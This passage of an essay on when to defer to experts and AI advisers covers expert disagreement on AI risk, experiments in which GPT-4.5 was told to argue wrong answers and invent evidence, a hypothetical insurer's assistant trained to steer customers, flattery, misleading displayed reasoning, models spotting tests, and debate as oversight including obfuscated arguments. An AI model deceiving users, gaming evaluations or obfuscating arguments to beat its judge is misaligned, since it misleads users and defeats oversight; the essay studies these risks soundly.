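Huemer recommends suspending judgement when experts disagree, and they disagree widely about the size of the risk. The odds given by the institute's concerned group were about 200 times those given by the sceptics. Even if the best estimate were the geometric mean of the two groups' odds, a probability of about 1.7%, each group's odds would be wrong by a factor of about 14. A layperson has no good basis for saying which group is closer, and should not claim to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%.

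His advice applies less well to other versions of the question. Most of the AI researchers surveyed and nearly all the superforecasters would say that AI probably won't cause human extinction. A layperson following a policy of credulity would therefore believe the same, although a worried minority, including some leading safety researchers, thinks otherwise. But most expert opinion supports putting serious effort into the danger. More than half the researchers in Sandle's report want to slow or stop development, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan whichever of them is right.

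Even the institute's two groups gave fairly similar forecasts over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

Suspending judgement also doesn't mean giving a catastrophe a 50% chance. None of the surveys or tournaments suggests a figure that high for AI researchers or superforecasters in general. Someone who suspends judgement about the exact number can still rule out near certainty in both directions, which leaves them in a similar position to someone who refuses to update and stays at 1%. On this subject, deference and epistemic learned helplessness differ by less than the experts do, since 1% is about eight times the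 sceptical group's estimate and a twentieth of the concerned group's.

### Deciding before the experts agree

A government can't suspend judgement about whether to pay for safety tests. If it does nothing until the experts agree, it makes the same choice as a government that is sure the tests aren't worthwhile. Agreement could take a very long time, given how little the concerned and sceptical groups expected to learn by 2030.

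Some decisions are the same whichever group is right. One example is the $50 billion programme that would cut a tenth off the risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, it would save 12,000 lives on average, at about $4.2 million each. At the concerned group's 20%, it would save two million, at $25,000 each. Both figures are below the $10 million that US officials would pay to prevent a death, so both groups should support the programme if they believe it would work that well. The sceptics should reject it if it would cut the risk by less than about 4%, while the concerned group could support it even if it cut the risk by only 0.025%.

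Whether more expensive measures are worthwhile does depend on who is right. A long pause in AI development that cost $5 trillion and halved the risk would save lives at $500,000 each on the concerned group's estimate, but at about $83 million each on the sceptics'. Averaging their forecasts doesn't resolve that disagreement. The cost of a pause is also uncertain, and a pause would delay medicines and other benefits. Economists know more about these losses than AI researchers do, but neither has special knowledge of how much prosperity people should give up to be safer.

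## Whether to trust an AI adviser

Someone who can't tell which human experts to believe can now ask an AI, which may give a better answer than any expert they could consult. But the AI may also be better than those experts at defending a falsehood, since AI already changes people's opinions more than champion debaters do. A person who ignores everything an AI tells them about medicine loses some of the best information available, but deferring to it leaves them with no protection when it is wrong, and they will probably find its reasons convincing then too.

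An AI adviser's answer can be good evidence even when its argument is not. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about drug interactions correctly, and can make a wrong answer sound as good as a right one. How convincing its argument sounds is then no evidence that the answer is right (a likelihood ratio of 1), but the answer itself has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 5, or 19. A user should therefore ignore how persuasive the argument is and still believe the answer. This combines epistemic learned helplessness about the argument with deference to the answer. It works as long as the 95% figure holds for the question the user is asking, and most of the difficulty is in establishing that.

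### Whether an AI can be an authority

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), he thinks people relate to AI much as they relate to human authorities, in that it knows more than they do, they can't see how it reaches its answers, and they defer to it. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald counts as an authority anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. Bell objects that this definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also rejects Hauswald's idea, arguing that even highly accurate AI systems can't have genuine expertise.

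Whether relying on an AI adviser counts as "trust" matters little to someone deciding what to believe. An AI adviser is more like a human expert than like tree rings, which people rightly rely on to date old beams. The company that trained it could have shaped its answers to suit someone's interests, and it can defend whatever it says.

Bell suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness, unless some difference between the two matters to the question. A novice choosing between two AI systems could then look at their records, their possible biases and whether other systems agree, as Goldman recommends for human experts. But thousands of copies of one model can agree without adding any evidence.

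Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what should happen to a user's own reasons once an AI has answered. He first sets out the case for preemption, in which the AI's answer replaces those reasons. The case rests on Raz's argument from track records, and Lange thinks it looks especially attractive for AI because a system that reads scans doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. However, the company that sells the system has commercial interests that can influence how it trains the system.

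Lange rejects preemption because he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. An authority may have missed something the user knows, but a user who has seen an AI succeed repeatedly will tend to assume that it has taken everything into account. People can sometimes recognise a bad human authority from hesitation or incoherence, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output also ends up with a diagnosis they do not understand.

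His alternative is a version of the total evidence view, on which users count the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. They normally defer, but hold back or think again in four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
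- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In the last case, the user can give the AI the missing information and ask again, or weigh that information against the AI's answer. This departs less from preemption than it seems to, because the user still simply defers outside the four situations, and Grundmann's version of preemption also stops applying when a layperson has evidence that the expert lacks.

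Lange's account gives a sensible answer to the problem of opacity. Users don't have to understand how an AI works if they have good evidence that it is reliable and keep checking that it still is. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes a related point about AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a prediction, but the paper argues that scientists can rely on such a system without trusting anyone who understands it. They can compare its predictions with shapes that other scientists have measured in the laboratory.

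Hidden errors are harder to deal with, because each of the four exceptions requires the user to notice something. An AI that is wrong only on questions nobody checks will show no sign of bias, and a user who knows little about the subject will seldom know of a reason the AI overlooked. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his conditions, though he thinks some medical imaging systems come close because they do one narrow job and have been clinically tested. People use general chatbots for so many subjects that nobody can have validated them on all of them.

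Lange also hopes that his approach will keep human experts in practice, since they have to stay alert for exceptions. Staying alert may be difficult when exceptions are rare. If an AI misreads one scan in 1,000, a doctor who checks 20 a day will come across an error about once every 50 working days, and could easily lose the habit of looking in between.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice that an adviser is unreliable. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions were tricky enough that people got only about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers.

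In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent evidence. Depending on the group, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people switched to its answer.

| Confidence before the last conversation | Did people learn the right answers as they went along? | Adviser right every time so far | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
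|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People relied much more on the good adviser than on the bad one if they learned the right answer after each conversation. Otherwise, they relied on both about equally. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad adviser.

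In the last two rows, the participant's own answer was always correct and the adviser always argued for the wrong one. The 67% were therefore people who had been almost certain of a correct answer until the adviser talked them out of it. The adviser had been right four times in a row before that, and this honest record made its later false argument more persuasive.

The first row also shows that 61% of participants adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. By Laplace's rule of succession, such an adviser has about a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time. The participants had almost no view of their own on the last question, so they should have chosen whichever answer the adviser argued against. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 afterwards, so they did know that something was wrong with it.

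They were much less sure what was wrong with the adviser, and rated honest mistakes and instructions to argue for wrong answers as about equally likely. The difference affects whether to trust the adviser on other subjects. An adviser that is bad at physics may still be good at law, but one instructed to mislead could be unreliable on any subject the instructions cover.

People relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and mainly adjusted by losing trust when they saw it fail. The researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to gain trust as a good adviser proved itself. Heavy initial trust is a poor starting point for advice about careers or diet, where it may take years to learn whether the advice was good.

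People are probably more careful than these experiments suggest when something important is at stake. The participants in the first three were students who earned nothing extra for a correct answer, and the conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes. Getting no feedback is also unusual, because people who use the same AI for months will catch some of its mistakes.

### Human advisers and the truth

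The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with other participants as advisers. Everyone learned the right answers as they went along. Over the five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

A good record made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, but it had no clear effect for human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer if it had been right every time, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

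The comparison doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust human experts, because the human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, often without understanding it. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A listener has good reason to give little credit to an adviser who explains a right answer badly. The result might have been different if the advisers had been physics teachers.

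Being right helped the human advisers more than it helped the AI. In the last conversation, the humans persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, a ratio of only 1.2, though this difference too could be chance. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer after getting the question right, persuading only 26%. When they defended a right answer they had at first rejected, they persuaded 74%. If people find it hard to argue for what they know is false, listeners have some protection against human liars that they may not have against an AI.

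Jones and colleagues also combined the four experiments to see when being right made the AI more persuasive. They estimated that among people 50% confident in their first answer, the AI would persuade 83% when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Among people 90% confident, it would persuade 77% and 60%. This difference came almost entirely from people who were confident and correct, and so resisted the wrong answer.

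Such people can't easily tell that they belong to this group. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were still wrong 45% of the time. The researchers chose difficult questions, so people will do better on ordinary ones, but feeling sure is still a weak reason to overrule an adviser. The truth advantage may also come from the AI arguing better for answers it would have given anyway, rather than from truth itself. When it argued for a right answer, that was usually the answer it would have given.

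People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not. This suggests that people may not be able to rely on their own expertise to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI succeeded more often when it flattered people in its opening message, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure that it was the cause.

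### When the AI shows its reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This often makes the answer more accurate, but the steps don't always match the process that produced it. Users often see only another model's summary of the steps, or a label such as "analysing".

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displayed reasoning encourages users to think of an AI system as a mind. They don't claim that this alone makes people defer. Most of us wouldn't let the average stranger calculate a drug dose, even though strangers obviously have minds. Displayed reasoning makes an AI look capable of judgement, and users defer if they also believe its judgement is better than theirs. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should avoid asking models to explain their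 answers.

Their argument is conceptual, but an experiment by Jones and colleagues bears on the advice. It found that people were easier to mislead when the AI gave reasons. When the AI supported a wrong answer in the last round, it persuaded 42% of participants who talked to it and 17% of those who saw only a message calling that answer correct.

But without reasons, people could not tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first four rounds, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the AI, the bare message persuaded 25% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversation persuaded 81% when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. A user who follows Lack and colleagues' advice will therefore be harder to fool, but will lose useful evidence about whether the AI is right.

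A better rule is to ask for reasons and use only the ones that can be checked. If an AI says a medicine is safe because the body clears it within a day, the user can look up how long clearance takes, but the user learns very little from the AI's claim that it carefully considered every possible interaction. Mills's sources reported that models sometimes write misleading accounts of their own reasoning.

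Few people check an AI's sources. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI summary click through to confirm that it represents the source correctly. Someone who won't look anything up may be better off with a bare answer from a system that has a good record.

### A record on the wrong questions

An adviser's excellent record can mislead if it comes from questions on which the adviser had no incentive to give a wrong answer. Suppose an insurance company offers its customers a free AI assistant that answers 95% of ordinary yes-or-no questions correctly, such as whether a customer has to declare a bicycle. But the company has trained it to keep customers, so it tells anyone who asks about moving to a rival to stay. If staying is the better choice for half of the customers who ask, the assistant is right only 50% of the time on this question.

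The assistant's advice to stay has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it gives the same advice whether or not staying is better. Consider a customer who has compared a few prices and thinks there is a 40% chance that staying is better. The advice should leave her estimate at 40%, but if she treats the assistant as 95% reliable, she will multiply her odds by 19 and become 93% sure that staying is better.

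In practice she won't know how the company trained its assistant. The next table shows what she should believe after it tells her to stay, depending on how likely she thinks it is that the assistant always gives this advice.

| Chance that the assistant always says "stay" | Likelihood ratio of its advice | Probability that staying is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 93% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 81% |
| 25% | 3.3 | 69% |
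| 50% | 1.9 | 55% |
| 100% | 1 | 40% |

Even a 10% suspicion that the assistant always says "stay" lowers the ratio by about two-thirds, which removes much of the value of that advice. But if the assistant tells her to leave, the ratio in favour of leaving is still 19 at every level of suspicion short of certainty, because an assistant that always said "stay" would never have given that answer.

The customer can't settle the matter by checking the assistant's past answers. She might have checked 200 and found 190 correct, but if all 200 were answers to ordinary questions, the result would have been the same whatever the company had trained the assistant to say about rivals. Including a few questions about leaving would hardly help, because if they make up one in 20, the assistant's overall accuracy is still about 93%.

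Lange's first exception covers this case only if people define the area of validation carefully. Questions about changing insurer belong to the same subject as questions about declaring a bicycle, but the company gains from a particular answer to the former. A test of an adviser therefore has to cover every subject it claims to know, including questions on which its aims might differ from the user's.

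The same problem arises even when no company is trying to sell anything. Developers sometimes train an AI to pursue something they didn't intend, as OpenAI did when it rewarded flattery. A user could confirm that such a model is excellent at arithmetic and chemistry and still have no evidence about how well it judges their business plan.

### Asking again

A user who doubts an AI's advice may ask it the same question in a new conversation. This catches some careless errors, because a model can make a mistake on one attempt and not on the next. It does not catch an error that comes from the model's training.

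Suppose the insurance customer asks twice and hears "stay" both times. If there is a 10% chance that the assistant always says "stay", the two answers together raise the odds that staying is right only about 9-fold, even if its ordinary mistakes are completely independent. She would be overlooking that chance if she multiplied 19 by 19 and concluded that the odds had risen 361-fold. However many times the assistant repeats the answer, the increase can't exceed 10-fold, because even if staying is wrong, there is at least a 10% chance that she would hear "stay" every time.

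Asking the model to argue as a sceptic has the same limitation. Its criticisms may be useful if the user can check them, but the model writing them has the same training and owner as before.

A model from another company is closer to a second opinion. It wasn't set up to keep the customer with the insurer, though it may have learned from many of the same documents and so repeat the same factual mistakes. Even a rival insurer's assistant would be useful, since the rival has a reason to point out whatever the insurer's assistant left out. A person with no stake who has seen the customer's policy may be better still, though less accurate than the AI on ordinary questions.

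### Learning from outcomes

People judge most machines by what happens when they use them. Lack and colleagues describe a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take. Its owner doesn't need to understand the software to stop believing the display. Jones and colleagues gave their participants feedback that likewise let them judge an adviser by its results, and only this feedback made them rely less on the bad adviser.

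Ten questions on which the insurer has something to gain would show customers far more about its assistant's advice to stay or leave than thousands of questions about bicycles would. Suppose the assistant is tested on ten cases in which an independent broker has already worked out whether the customer should leave. An adviser that is 95% accurate has a 91% chance of getting at least nine right, while one that is right half the time has about a 1% chance.

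The test works only if the assistant behaves as it would with a real customer. The company could train it to give good advice on the cases testers normally use, and a capable model may detect a test without being trained to. Testers can reduce the problem by randomly sampling real conversations and checking the advice later, when the assistant can no longer change it.

Outcomes are much less informative when they come late or have many causes. A person who takes an AI's career advice sees how one career turned out but never learns how the alternative would have gone. No single user can build a useful record on such questions. A regulator or a consumer organisation could follow thousands of people who received different advice, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the study had an answer.

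### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can accept an AI's conclusion without following the argument or trusting the AI. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, an author writes each step of a proof precisely enough for a small program to check that it follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. The program would reject the false proof that 1 = 0, because cancelling *a* − *b* from both sides requires a proof that *a* − *b* is not zero, and no such proof exists.

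This has become important because AI now produces mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. A reader with no training in the field can accept the formal result in those papers, but still has to follow the argument in the others or rely on somebody who has.

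Proof checking can also test what human experts believe. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a kind of mathematical symmetry, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Hardly anyone could have judged all of it personally. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, exposing errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. People who had deferred to mathematicians about the theorem were right, even though the written proof contained mistakes they could never have found.

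The reader still has to make sure that the statement the computer checked means what it appears to mean. Lean's main library of mathematics, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, because this makes many proofs simpler to write. The library therefore contains a correct proof that 1/0 = 0, and a newcomer could mistake this convention for a discovery. An AI could mislead people by proving a true statement and describing it as a more impressive one, so somebody has to read the definitions, which is still far less work than checking 15,000 pages.

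Most advice can't be written as a proof that a computer can check. A computer can check that a bridge design satisfies a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the soil under the bridge. It can't check whether a patient will tolerate a treatment or whether a customer's insurer will pay promptly. Proof checking is most useful for parts of a question, such as whether a program does what its specification requires, and leaves the rest to judgement or deference.

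### Setting two AI systems against each other

For questions that formal proof cannot settle, some researchers hope that a second AI can find the flaws in the first one's argument. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, each trying to win. The researchers hoped that a lie would be easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who knows much less than either debater could still reach the right answer.

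The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two AI systems took turns choosing them, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. This showed that competition could help a weak judge, but in a game where the systems could not fake pixels or make misleading speeches.

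Later experiments used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a long story that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

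More skilful debaters made the judges more accurate in that study, but Jones and colleagues point out that when the judge heard from only one adviser, greater skill reduced the advantage of arguing for the truth. The debate result is encouraging for anyone worried about an AI that can out-argue them, because having an equally skilled AI argue the other side can make that skill helpful.

However, the task made it unusually easy for the truth to win. The answer was in the story, and the debaters could show the judge quotations that a program had verified. A debater who lied about the plot could expect the opponent to quote the passage that proved it. Few public controversies can be settled by consulting an agreed text. In November 2026, Jones and colleagues were still calling for tests of this kind of debate on real-world factual questions like their own.

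Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) describes a deeper difficulty. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that it must contain a mistake somewhere, but neither side can find it.

For example, quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose one AI knows from such a test that an enormous number isn't prime, while its opponent insists that it is. The opponent sorts every possible divisor into a million groups and claims of each group that nothing in it divides the number. At least one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest AI would have to find a divisor, and for a large enough number that could take longer than anyone can wait.

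If only one group contains a divisor and the judge has time to check only one group, the judge has a one in a million chance of picking the right one. If the judge checks any other group, the argument will look sound. A judge who thinks people must either refute an argument or accept it will then side with the liar. In this example the honest AI could show the judge its own quick test, but on a question about economics or medicine there may be no quick test to show.

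The judge could adopt something like Alexander's policy and refuse to be persuaded by any argument too long to check. That would stop the dishonest debater from winning this way, but it would also keep the judge from accepting true conclusions that need a long argument, including, for decades, the classification of finite simple groups.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example of the million groups, an honest estimator could say that each claim is very probably true but that they are almost certainly not all true together.

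Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under this method without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the steps, so it doesn't cover some of the most troublesome cases, including arguments like the one about divisors, in which a one-in-a-million doubt about each step decides the answer.

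Debate also depends on the two systems actually competing. Two copies of the insurer's assistant might argue vigorously about premiums without either mentioning that a rival insurer is cheaper.
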